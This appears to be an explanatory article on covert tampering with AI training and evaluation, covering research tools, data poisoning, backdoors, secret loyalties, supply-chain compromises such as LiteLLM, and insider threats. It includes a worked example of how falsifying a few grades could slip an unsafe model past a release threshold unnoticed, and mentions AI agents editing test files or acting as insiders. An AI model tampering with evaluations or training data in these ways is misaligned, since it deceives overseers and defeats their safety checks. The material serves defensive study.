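# Covert tampering with AI training and evaluation through research tools

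## The tools of AI research and what tampering with them could do

Covert tampering with AI training and evaluation means deliberately altering code, data, records or results without authorization while an AI model is being developed, and trying to hide the change from the people who rely on them. The subject lies between computer security and AI safety, and centers on research tooling, the shared software a team uses to write, run, record and test its experiments. A company that trains a large model sees very little of the training directly. Its staff look at charts, tables and scores produced by the tools. Anyone who can secretly change what passes through the tools can therefore change the model, or what the company believes about it.

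### How developers train and test a model

A large AI model is a network of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the model does better on examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, divides development into stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material, filter out duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of these examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge.

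Post-training then adapts the base model to its uses. Developers may train it further on a chosen set of examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards good ones and penalizes bad ones. The judgments behind those rewards, called reward data, can come from people who rate answers, from another AI model, or from a program that checks the answer, which is possible in mathematics and coding. According to the same report, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Because they use test scores to decide what to change and when to stop, a false score can lead them to fix the wrong thing or stop too early.

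### What each tool does

Much of this work starts in a notebook, a document that combines notes, code and the code's output. Notebooks suit exploration because a researcher can run one piece of code, see a table or chart directly below it, and try again.

A team running many experiments needs an experiment tracker, a service that records each run's settings, scores and output files. MLflow, a widely used tracker, also records the code version and the start and end times. It stores these details separately from large files, such as model weights. It can link a score to a particular dataset and checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). Someone working alone can keep all this on a laptop, but teams usually share a server.

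The data store holds the raw text, reward data, test questions and saved checkpoints used in training and testing. Several groups depend on it. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labor in which data engineers bring in and clean the data, and data scientists train and validate models on it. A change to a file in the store carries into every later run that reads that file.

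AI researchers write only a small part of the code they run. The rest comes from outside libraries, which many companies install from a package mirror, an internal server that stores copies of outside software. A mirror gives the company one place to inspect incoming software, but a tampered copy there can reach every machine that installs it.

Researchers test models with an evaluation harness, a program that gives a model test tasks, collects its answers and computes the score. *Inspect*, made by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is a public example. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains samples, each pairing a prompt with a target. For example, the prompt might be a short story about someone moving a sweater, and the target the correct answer, "pantry". The solver gives the prompt to the model and collects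 its output. The scorer compares the output with the target, either by matching text or by asking another model to grade it. According to the institute's *Log Files*, Inspect logs each evaluation, including the task, the model, and every sample's input, output, target and score.

### What reaches the record and what does not

The tools on this list may not record everything that matters. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about moving from notebook prototypes to automated systems. They found that the person running a notebook has to do the checking. After each piece of code, the researcher glances at the output, judges whether the numbers look right and decides whether to go on. None of that judgment is in the file. Shome and colleagues call the result "oversight debt", because the team has to build automated substitutes for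 the researcher's checks once nobody is watching each step.

Their interviewees described many such substitutes. They save copies of the data between stages so that someone can inspect them later. They write tests for missing or out-of-range values, some of which halt the whole pipeline. They also add logs, experiment trackers, and audit trails that tie each prediction to its inputs.

Gaps remain. A researcher's reasons for dropping data are lost unless somebody copies them out of the notebook. Some practitioners keep the same code in both a notebook and a script, and the two versions can diverge without raising an error. One interviewee who handles sensitive client data said the team could not store anything. Another recalled a change to a database query at a company where developers deliberately didn't tell the operations team about their decisions, to reduce coordination. A fault like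 this feeds wrong values into business decisions without stopping the pipeline, and in this case the damage could have come close to millions of euros. The team added automatic alerts afterward.

Nobody in that story meant harm, but a saboteur's change to the same query would have been just as hard to see. Tests for missing or out-of-range values are also a weak defense against a saboteur who picks plausible ones. Provenance, a checkable record of where a file came from and what was done to it, would help more. Zhang and colleagues recommend it partly for detecting altered data and unauthorized changes to models. The interviews don't show how common any of these gaps are. Shome and colleagues recruited through their own networks and social media, and their interviewees mostly build models into products in fields such as banking, health care and technology, which is fairly different from training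 the largest models.

### Three harms

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) lists what a rogue employee or AI model inside a company could corrupt: synthetic training data, reinforcement learning environments, evaluations, training code, and the AI models that act as graders. Most of the resulting damage takes one of three forms.

Tampering could give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular condition is met. Attackers usually create backdoors through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that in backdoor poisoning the attacker puts a pattern into the training examples and needs the same pattern to appear in later inputs. Ordinary testing can therefore miss a backdoor if the test set happens not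 to contain the pattern. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, contrast this with a general political slant, which evaluators can find by asking the model about politics many times.

Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever the judgments in its reward data favor. If someone skews those judgments, the model's behavior shifts in that direction generally, without needing a hidden condition to trigger it. The training charts still look healthy because the model really is getting better at earning the reward.

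A weakened safety evaluation misleads the company about the model without changing the model itself, because the model passes a test that should have revealed a danger. This can also hide the other two harms, since a safety test is one of the few places where a backdoor or a tilted reward might be discovered.

### Integrity, error and reward hacking

Computer security traditionally has three goals, which Banerjee and Aarne apply to AI. Confidentiality means keeping things such as model weights secret. Integrity means keeping the model, its data and the systems around it free of tampering. Availability means keeping the service up when people need it. Stealing the weights breaks confidentiality, and knocking the data center offline breaks availability. Backdooring the model breaks integrity, even if the weights stay secret and the service stays up.

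Sources draw the lines between these categories slightly differently. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, classes data poisoning and backdoors as attacks on integrity. NIST does the same for poisoning that makes a model serve the attacker's purpose, but it classes poisoning meant to deny users reliable service as an attack on availability. Banerjee and Aarne treat any deliberate degrading of a model's abilities as a breach of integrity. They also argue that integrity is the neglected goal of the three. Companies work to prevent outages because outages cost them money, and a report by the RAND research institute maps out how to protect model weights from theft, but there is no equivalent framework for integrity.

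Tampering also has to be deliberate. NIST and Delaney and colleagues both exclude accidental flaws, a distinction that is reasonable in principle but harder to apply to an actual wrong score. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, guidance for a library of ready-made tests, warns that after a test changes, people may mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the model. An outsider who saw only the two scores could not tell whether the test had been changed innocently or sabotaged. Reading the logs helps. Patey, Allaire and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from the British and US government AI testing bodies, propose a procedure for doing so, partly to check whether an evaluation worked as intended. They write that the field still lacks a standard approach.

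Reward hacking also differs from tampering. It means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, as when a coding model passes its tests by writing a program that recognizes those particular tests and returns the expected answers. The record that the tests passed is accurate, but passing them was a poor measure of good code. The distinction is less clear when a model gets its score by editing the test file, because that is also an unauthorized change. Whether to call it tampering then depends on what the model was trying to do, which is often unknown.

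### A safety score from prompt to release

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a new model on 500 prompts that ask for dangerous help. Its rule allows release if the model answers at most 15 of them (3 percent) unsafely. The model gives 22 unsafe answers, all to the 100 hardest prompts. Its true rate of unsafe answers is therefore 4.4 percent, and the company should hold the release.

| Step | Who can write to the record | What a wrong value would do |
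|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | The evaluation team, and any person or AI agent with write access to the data store | With easy prompts in place of half the hard ones, the model would fail about 11 times and score 2.2 percent. Every later record would be accurate, but about an easier test. |
| Answers | Engineers who run the model and the harness, and whoever controls the packages these use | Answers from an earlier, more cautious version would give a correct score for the wrong model. |
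| Grades | Whoever maintains the scorer, and anyone who can edit the log | Eight unsafe answers graded as safe would leave 14, or 2.8 percent, which is a pass. |
| Tracker entry | Anyone with editing rights, and the scripts that post results | An entry of 2.8 percent would contradict the log, but only a person who opened both would find out. |
| Release decision | The staff who write the summary and the managers who sign it | The model would go out with a failure rate almost half as high again as the limit. |

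Some of these steps already have protections. Grading can take place well after the model has answered, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* explains that a new round of grading normally adds its scores beside the old ones, although users can choose to replace them. For corrections by hand, Inspect has an editing function that keeps the earlier value and records the editor's name and reason. This helps keep honest corrections in order, but editors enter the name and reason themselves, so the history does not prove who made a change. On the tracker, MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes separate permission levels for reading, using, editing and managing, and a colleague with only the first two cannot modify an entry. It is therefore worth knowing which people and programs have editing rights, and a busy team may have many of them.

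Tampering at the grading step changes only eight of 500 grades, which lowers the reported failure rate from 4.4 percent to 2.8 percent, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. A score from a limited number of prompts always carries some chance variation, usually measured by the standard error, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the failure rate and n the number of prompts. Here that is the square root of 0.044 × 0.956/500, or about 0.9 percentage points. Inspect Evals advises treating differences within roughly two standard errors as noise, and the 1.6-point difference falls within that range of about 1.8 points. A reviewer who remembered an earlier, accurate result of 4.4 percent would therefore have no statistical reason to suspect the 2.8 percent score.

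Chance alone could produce the same result. If the model's true failure rate on prompts of this kind is 4.4 percent, a fresh set of 500 would produce 15 or fewer failures about 7 percent of the time. Regrading the same 500 saved answers is a much more sensitive check than testing a fresh set, because the answers no longer vary and eight reversed grades would stand out against whatever inconsistency the grader has. Regrading would not detect a swapped prompt or an answer from the wrong model.

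### Who might do it

An outside attacker has no legitimate access and must either break in or work through something the company takes in from outside, such as public web data or a software package. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to attempt an attack on a model's integrity. They largely set aside criminals seeking money, because theft and ransom pay better. They point out that an outsider who poisons public data cannot control whether it gets past the company's filters. Post-training data is mostly private, and tampering with it generally requires inside access.

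An employee has that access and knows which checks exist. The same is increasingly true of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code and using other software. Delaney and colleagues note that companies' internal models, like the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluation pipelines and model weights. In the example above, an agent could have write permission at every step before the release decision.

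Opinions differ on which of these matters most. Some see mainly a software supply-chain problem, to be solved with ordinary software security, because attackers have already reached AI developers through software that the developers trusted and installed. Others see trusted people as the main danger, because an employee doesn't need to break in and could even give a model a secret loyalty, a trained disposition to advance one party's interests without disclosing it. Others regard AI agents as the new insiders, because they have the permissions of staff and may have aims that their developers never intended. Still others think cheating and plain error matter more than covert sabotage because they already spoil results.

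## The view that this is a software supply-chain problem

People who take this view think AI research has a long-standing software weakness and mostly needs the precautions that security engineers have recommended for years. Most of an AI team's tools are ordinary Python packages from the same public index that other programmers use, so the team is exposed to the same supply-chain compromises, which are attacks that arrive through trusted software. After one such attack in March 2026, the security company Trend Micro, in *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, called the attackers' methods "the same old supply chain crowbars" and argued that attackers have no reason to devise clever tricks against a language model when a poisoned package will give them a company's servers.

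### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Although it did not involve AI, the SolarWinds attack shows what a patient attacker can do. SolarWinds, a Texas company, made Orion, a program that large organizations used to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the system that turned Orion's source code into a finished program and made it insert hidden code, so the source code itself still looked clean. From March 2020, SolarWinds signed the tampered updates and sent them out as usual, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The operation lasted until December 2020, when FireEye, a security firm that was itself a victim, investigated a suspicious login involving a second phone that someone had registered to an employee's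 account.

XZ Utils is a small, free compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. A person using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021 and, over about two years, became a trusted maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with concealed code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's machines. About five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing database software, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on March 29, before the tampered version had reached most of the Linux releases that companies rely on.

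Code review did not catch the tampering in either case. FireEye noticed an odd phone registration, and Freund noticed a delay that most people would have ignored.

### PyTorch and the first LiteLLM compromise

*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) describes an attack on users of PyTorch, a library that researchers use to build and train neural networks. People who installed PyTorch's nightly build (an automatic daily test version) on Linux between December 25 and 30, 2022 got a malicious package in place of Triton, another package that PyTorch needs. The attacker had not changed PyTorch's own code. The fake Triton searched the machine for sensitive information and sent it out. PyTorch's maintainers learned of the malicious package on December 30 and told users to uninstall it.

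LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a team send requests to many companies' language models through one interface, was compromised twice in 2026. Teams usually store their access keys for those models in it. The first compromise began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for security flaws. Attackers had stolen access to Trivy's release system. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, the Trivy team disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a user or program has access), but missed some. On March 19 the attackers used the remaining credentials to spread a tampered version of the scanner. It stole credentials and then ran the scan, so the job appeared to finish normally.

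LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases its software, used the scanner Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, named three problems with the pipeline. It did not pin Trivy to one known version. All its steps shared one environment, so Trivy could see credentials meant for other steps. And the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were kept in that environment permanently. On March 24 the attackers used the publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public index for Python software. The source code on GitHub was not compromised.

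The Trivy link is the maintainers' best understanding, and outside evidence supports it. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces one campaign from Trivy through several other tools to LiteLLM and, three days later, to a package called telnyx. Datadog and others attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have since charged two alleged members.

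FutureSearch, which published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026), was the first to alert PyPI. Users also posted a warning on GitHub, but someone closed it from the owner's account, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. In all, 13 users reported the package to PyPI. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine came at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads in between.

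Other figures are lower. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports about 40 minutes of exposure, and *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's timing is probably the most reliable, since PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

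In August two security firms, CloudSEK and Hudson Rock, reported that the attackers had harvested credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* also gives CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 compromised build pipelines. That is more than three times PyPI's count of LiteLLM downloads, so the total may include thefts from elsewhere in the campaign. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, found that some of the keys still worked nearly five months after the attack, even though the organization concerned insisted it had replaced them.

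### LiteLLM 1.107.0

The second compromise grew out of a mistake. Jensen and Wang (2026) give the maintainers' account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On May 27 someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system that ran AI coding agents. Staff soon spotted the error, removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the keys in it, but they never revoked the master key.

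On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token, which works in place of a password. The agents needed a token to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and its permissions were unrestricted, so the attacker now controlled every repository. GitHub did not ask for a second factor because it issues these tokens after two-factor login. The attacker then used automated jobs on LiteLLM's own repositories to take tokens from two engineers with maintainer privileges. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds that the attacker deleted the records of those jobs minutes later.

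The attacker next tried to make the release system fetch its code from a lookalike repository. The attacker first submitted an ordinary-looking proposal but could not get it approved, then used the owner's token on October 21 to switch off the restriction. As a second safeguard, releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But that same week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

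LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a valid signature showed only that the file came from that pipeline. Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported it at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. Container images, which package LiteLLM with everything it needs to run, stayed up until 14:20 while staff woke the people who had access to the registry.

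The malware ran every time Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, the malware collected logins for cloud services, keys for remote access to servers, secrets from build pipelines, browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools, and the model companies' keys stored in LiteLLM's database. It also let the attacker run further code on the machine.

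The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release. Martin reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach. This fits a known crime in which thieves run AI services on a victim's account at the victim's expense. As of October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from the release.

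Neither LiteLLM compromise had a cause specific to AI. In both, the people responsible knew that credentials had leaked but failed to cancel all of them. In the October case, the powerful token was there for AI agents to use, but giving a program its owner's full permissions is a mistake that long predates them.

### How exposed research software is

Hegewald and Beyer measured how well research software follows standard security practice. They ran OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10, on 3,248 GitHub repositories, most of them for software in a peer-reviewed journal. The average score was 3.5, below the minimum of 7 recommended by the organization behind the tool. Earlier research found averages of about 4.8 for packages on PyPI and on npm, the main index for JavaScript, but those scores came from an older version of the tool and may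 not be comparable.

The lowest marks were for practices that would make tampering harder. The tool found a published release in only 14 percent of the repositories, and 97 percent of those scored zero for signing, which lets users check that nobody has altered a file since its maker signed it. About 70 percent scored zero for branch protection, the rules that stop people from changing a project's main code without review, and about 63 percent scored zero for code review itself. The projects did better at avoiding known mistakes, with 99 percent having none of the dangerous automation patterns the tool looks for.

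These scores measure security practices, and a project with poor practices may never be attacked. A project with a single author has nobody else to review the code, so a low score for code review may have little to do with carelessness. The sample covers academic software from all disciplines, so it is weak evidence about the private systems of large AI companies, although those companies also depend on free packages that small groups maintain. High scores would not have been enough to protect LiteLLM in October, because the attacker turned off its branch protection.

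Notebooks have a different weakness. In *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025) studied Jupyter, the most popular notebook software. They found security problems in the programs that run and share notebooks, but none in the notebook documents. Among 40,962 code changes in 156 repositories, they identified 62 that dealt with security. The largest group, 19, fixed failures of protective mechanisms, and 14 of those concerned a flaw that lets a malicious web page send commands using a visitor's login. Another 17 fixed poor access control. They also collected 60 public vulnerability reports from 2015 to 2024. The number of reports mentioning Jupyter doubled between 2023 and 2024, though that could mean only that more people were looking.

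Jiang and colleagues trace much of this to Jupyter's origins as a tool for one person on one computer. Organizations now run it on company networks and in the cloud. A few of the 62 changes loosened security because the proper settings inconvenienced people working alone.

They also found, more importantly for tampering, that standard tools for comparing versions handle notebooks badly, because the output is in the same file as the code. If a researcher edits a few lines and reruns a chart, the comparison may show thousands of changed lines. In one real example, a correction only swapped two inputs in a single line, but the comparison also showed a different input file and a large block of new numbers. A dishonest edit of the same size would be just as easy to miss.

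### Known remedies and the time they need

The standard advice is to pin packages and keep a lock file, which records a digital fingerprint of each one so that the installer rejects anything different. This takes little effort, but many teams don't do it. Of the 2,337 packages Hnyk found that depended on LiteLLM, 88 percent did not pin it tightly enough to avoid the malicious March versions. PyPI reached a similar conclusion from its own traffic. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the 152 minutes of exposure. The actual figure was 119,000, which suggests that 40 to 50 percent of installs were fetching the newest version.

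In March, people who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it used pinned packages. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway, recommends in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that companies install from a package mirror that holds only versions they have vetted. The mirror also needs protection, since AI agents have already attacked one.

PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", which makes the installer ignore any version released in, for example, the last three days. This gives researchers and PyPI's staff time to find malware before users install it. A cooldown would have helped against the attacks that were discovered before it ended.

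| Case | Time before discovery or removal | Effect of a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | None |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | None |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Up to five days | Protection for the first three days |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Full protection |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Full protection |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | Full protection |

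A cooldown would therefore have kept out the malware in all three cases from 2026, but it also delays security updates unless the team makes exceptions for them. It relies on somebody else finding the problem during the waiting period, so it would not have stopped the SolarWinds or XZ attacks, which are closer to what a saboteur would attempt.

LiteLLM's experience shows the risk of relying on a single fix. After March it separated the stages of its pipeline, began signing its container images and moved toward short-lived publishing credentials, so that there would be no permanent password to steal. In October the attacker used developers' accounts to take over the pipeline and publish malware. Mozilla.ai writes that an attacker with a developer's account could not do this to its own releases, because they can reach PyPI only through its automated pipeline, but LiteLLM's pipeline was what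 the attacker took over. Still, revoking one key in May would have stopped the attack. This supports the supply-chain view, because it means the remedies were adequate and LiteLLM did not apply them consistently.

### What the attackers wanted

None of the public accounts of these compromises describes an altered training run or test result. The fake Triton package copied information from researchers' machines. All three malicious LiteLLM releases, two in March and one in October, collected credentials. Jensen and Wang found that the October attacker, while exploring LiteLLM's own systems, mainly sought keys for running AI models. The closest to an exception is a 2022 attack on Jupyter, mentioned by Jiang and colleagues, in which criminals encrypted users' notebooks and demanded payment. The attack damaged research files, but the victims knew at once because the criminals had to reveal it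 to demand a ransom.

Supply-chain attacks are better suited to stealing keys than to altering experiments, mostly for financial reasons. Stolen keys are useful whoever the victim is, so an attacker can profit from tens of thousands of machines with one piece of malware. To alter an experiment usefully, the attacker must know which team owns the machine, what the team is training and which file matters. A mass attack on a popular package is a poor way to alter experiments, but a good way to get the access that a more selective attacker would need. SolarWinds followed this two-stage pattern. After 18,000 customers installed the update, the attackers followed up on only a small fraction of them. If anyone has used the LiteLLM credentials to tamper with a model, it would have happened in the second stage, at the victim's company, and a report about the package would not cover it.

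Theft is also easier to discover than tampering. The malware has to send what it steals somewhere, and the thief eventually tries the keys. An edited dataset produces no strange traffic or unexpected bill. Even an accidental fault can go unfixed for days if it causes no errors. From July 4, 2026, until a fix on July 10, two versions of the LiteLLM gateway mistakenly rearranged part of the instructions in certain requests to Anthropic's models. The answers were still correct, but the change disabled a feature that saves money by reusing earlier work. The only symptoms were a higher failure rate for that feature and higher costs, which doubled or tripled for the teams that complained. A similar change that did not affect the bill might have lasted much longer. A company that tests models through a gateway depends on it to pass on prompts and answers unchanged.

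The absence of known tampering is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, though it reasonably suggests that the criminals behind these particular attacks were after money.

In many cases, the stolen credentials would have been enough for sabotage. A cloud key can open the storage where a company keeps training data, reward data and checkpoints. Remote-login keys give access to the machines themselves, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that assigns jobs to groups of machines, can let an attacker start, stop or replace a training job. With a repository token, an attacker can propose changes to training code or an evaluation harness and, if the token is as powerful as the one at LiteLLM, approve them too. A token for publishing packages lets the attacker start another supply-chain attack, which is how the March campaign spread. Keys from the model companies are probably the least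 useful for tampering, since they mainly let the holder run models at someone else's expense.

The damage any of these could do depends on its permissions. An attacker with a read-only key can copy the test questions but cannot replace them. In the earlier example of the 500-prompt safety test, a thief would need a key with write access to the data store to swap the hard prompts for easy ones. Cloud permissions can be that narrow, but people do not always restrict them, as the LiteLLM token shows.

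Theft and tampering also call for different repairs. In March LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine, look for the malicious file and check which versions they had installed. These steps make sense after a theft, but they would not reveal whether someone had used a key to change a reward file during the hours or months when the key still worked, and replacing the key would not restore the file. To detect the change, the team would need to compare the file with a trustworthy earlier copy or check a log that the attacker could not edit. In October the attacker deleted some of LiteLLM's logs within minutes.

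The supply-chain view's account of how outsiders get in is well supported, and AI developers who ignore its advice are taking an unnecessary risk. The view is less useful once someone has permission to make changes. LiteLLM's attacker had to steal that permission from engineers, but the maintainer of XZ Utils had given Jia Tan permission to publish releases.

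## The view that trusted people are the main danger

People who see insiders as the main danger think that in most of AI research, insiders can do harm more easily than outsiders, as was the case with LiteLLM. The attacker who published a malicious version of LiteLLM in October 2026 needed an exposed key, several stolen tokens and eleven days, while any two of the company's engineers could have done it in a single day that week. An engineer on a training team already has the passwords, and because the job is to change code, data and settings, a harmful change looks like ordinary work. The engineer also knows which checks the team runs, which ones it skips near a deadline, and how far a score can move before somebody asks about it. In the example of the 500-prompt safety test, the people who run the test already know that eight false grades are enough to pass the model, which an outsider would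 have to find out.

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describe in detail who might tamper with a model and how. Their analysis supports much of the insider view, although they do not rank insiders as the top threat.

### Sabotage, subversion and poisoned data

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by their effect on the model. Model sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes it serve the attacker's interests, through a political slant, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to catch sabotage fairly easily, because benchmarks and performance monitoring measure the abilities it damages. A subverted model can do as well on those tests as one that hasn't been tampered with.

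Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route to both, partly because other routes leave clearer traces. If an attacker sets many of the model's weights to zero, the zeros stay in the file. Adding random noise to the weights sharply increases the model's errors, which engineers can see by comparing it with saved checkpoints. Replacing the whole model with a poisoned copy worries them more, but a digital fingerprint of the approved file would expose the swap. Security tools can flag a changed line of code, but a model trained on poisoned data may show no obvious mark, because it absorbs the poisoned examples into everything else it has learned.

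Insiders have an advantage here too, because they can read the company's data filters and write examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet post-training data less carefully, because they are on guard against the public internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. If a company uses its users' ratings in post-training, outsiders can still try to shift the model by rating dishonestly.

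Banerjee and Aarne leave out of their analysis the planting of bugs or inefficiencies in training infrastructure to slow a developer down, although they find it quite plausible. The omission matters because the known insider cases resemble this kind of sabotage more than they resemble data poisoning.

### How they rank the attackers

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist organizations, both "moderately likely" to try. Terrorist groups have less money and skill, so they would probably have to settle for crude poisoning of public data. Insiders might be recruited by a foreign intelligence service or motivated by ideology or a personal grievance.

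This ranking is based on a judgment about motives, resources and risks, not on a count of past cases. For states, the main precedents are attacks on nuclear programs and industrial control systems. Despite these precedents, Banerjee and Aarne thought it unlikely when they wrote that a state would invest much in degrading an AI model, because AI was not yet essential to developing weapons.

The top two categories also overlap, because a state that wants to alter private post-training data has to break in or recruit someone who works there. Whoever is behind the change, it is made with an employee's permissions, so the insider view is more convincing as a claim about access than about motive.

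Banerjee and Aarne expect the threat of prosecution to deter some employees, but US law on such tampering is not entirely clear. The Economic Espionage Act plainly applies if a foreign government is involved. Otherwise prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested it on an employee who subverted a model using legitimate access. Proving the foreign connection can also be hard. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI hardware and software, though he is not accused of altering anything. According to the OECD's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets; Economic Espionage Charges Overturned* (2026), a judge threw out his espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he meant to benefit China, but his conviction for stealing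 trade secrets still stands.

### Secret loyalties and who could create one

In the long run, Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties. Unlike a backdoored model, which waits for a particular condition, a model with a fully developed secret loyalty would look for opportunities in any task and work out for itself how to help the person, company or government it served. Any single act of this kind would look like an ordinary mistake. For example, the model might rate the company's products slightly too highly when comparing suppliers or, when reviewing code, fail to report a weakness that the government could exploit.

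The attacker might train both kinds of model in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne say the two differ mostly in capability, because a model must be able to plan and understand its own situation to scheme for somebody else. They judged that models at the time lacked these abilities but might soon gain them. Researchers have so far built narrower versions, which favor one party only under particular conditions.

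An apparently accidental case suggests what such behavior could look like. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

Few people could give a model a broad loyalty on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoned public data would be enough, because the attacker may need precise control over the model's behavior. That leaves the people who have access to post-training, and anyone who can recruit them or give them orders.

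Tampering with a model would appeal to a state because of its scale. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that millions of programmers use. By subverting it, an intelligence service could weaken software across a whole economy without attacking each organization separately.

Banerjee and Aarne also worry that if a company's models suddenly became much more powerful, its executives might be tempted to use them to shape public debate, influence policy or pursue their own interests. Executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might catch them. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its diesel cars had software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

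The usual definition of tampering as an unauthorized change also fits senior staff poorly, because they can authorize changes themselves. If a chief executive orders engineers to make a model favor the company, the change is fully authorized. Banerjee and Aarne avoid this problem by defining integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized" modifications, so a hidden change is a breach even if it was authorized.

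Executives rarely edit training data themselves, so they would need engineers to carry out the plan, and any of those engineers could refuse or tell someone. This is a real obstacle, but Volkswagen's fraud also needed many people and still lasted for years. Junior engineers who work directly on training could make a change alone, and their work attracts less attention than an executive's, but they have less power to switch off a check that gets in the way.

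### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with AI training. The story became public that October, and there are now four versions of it.

| Version | Period | What the intern did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media rumors, October 2024 | Not stated | Planted malicious code in the training system | Up to $10 million in losses, with 8,000 chips involved |
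| ByteDance, October and November 2024 | June and July 2024 | Altered code to disrupt a research project's training runs | Losses within that project only |
| The intern, October 2026 | About ten days | Stopped or froze one colleague's programs about five times | Damage to that colleague's experiments |
| Former colleagues, October 2026 | March to July 2024 | Altered shared files and disguised the results as random faults | Months of disruption to two projects |

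*The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported the rumors, including one that the intern had sat in meetings about the damage and pretended to know nothing. ByteDance confirmed the interference but called the figures "seriously exaggerated". It said he had worked on its commercial technology team and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

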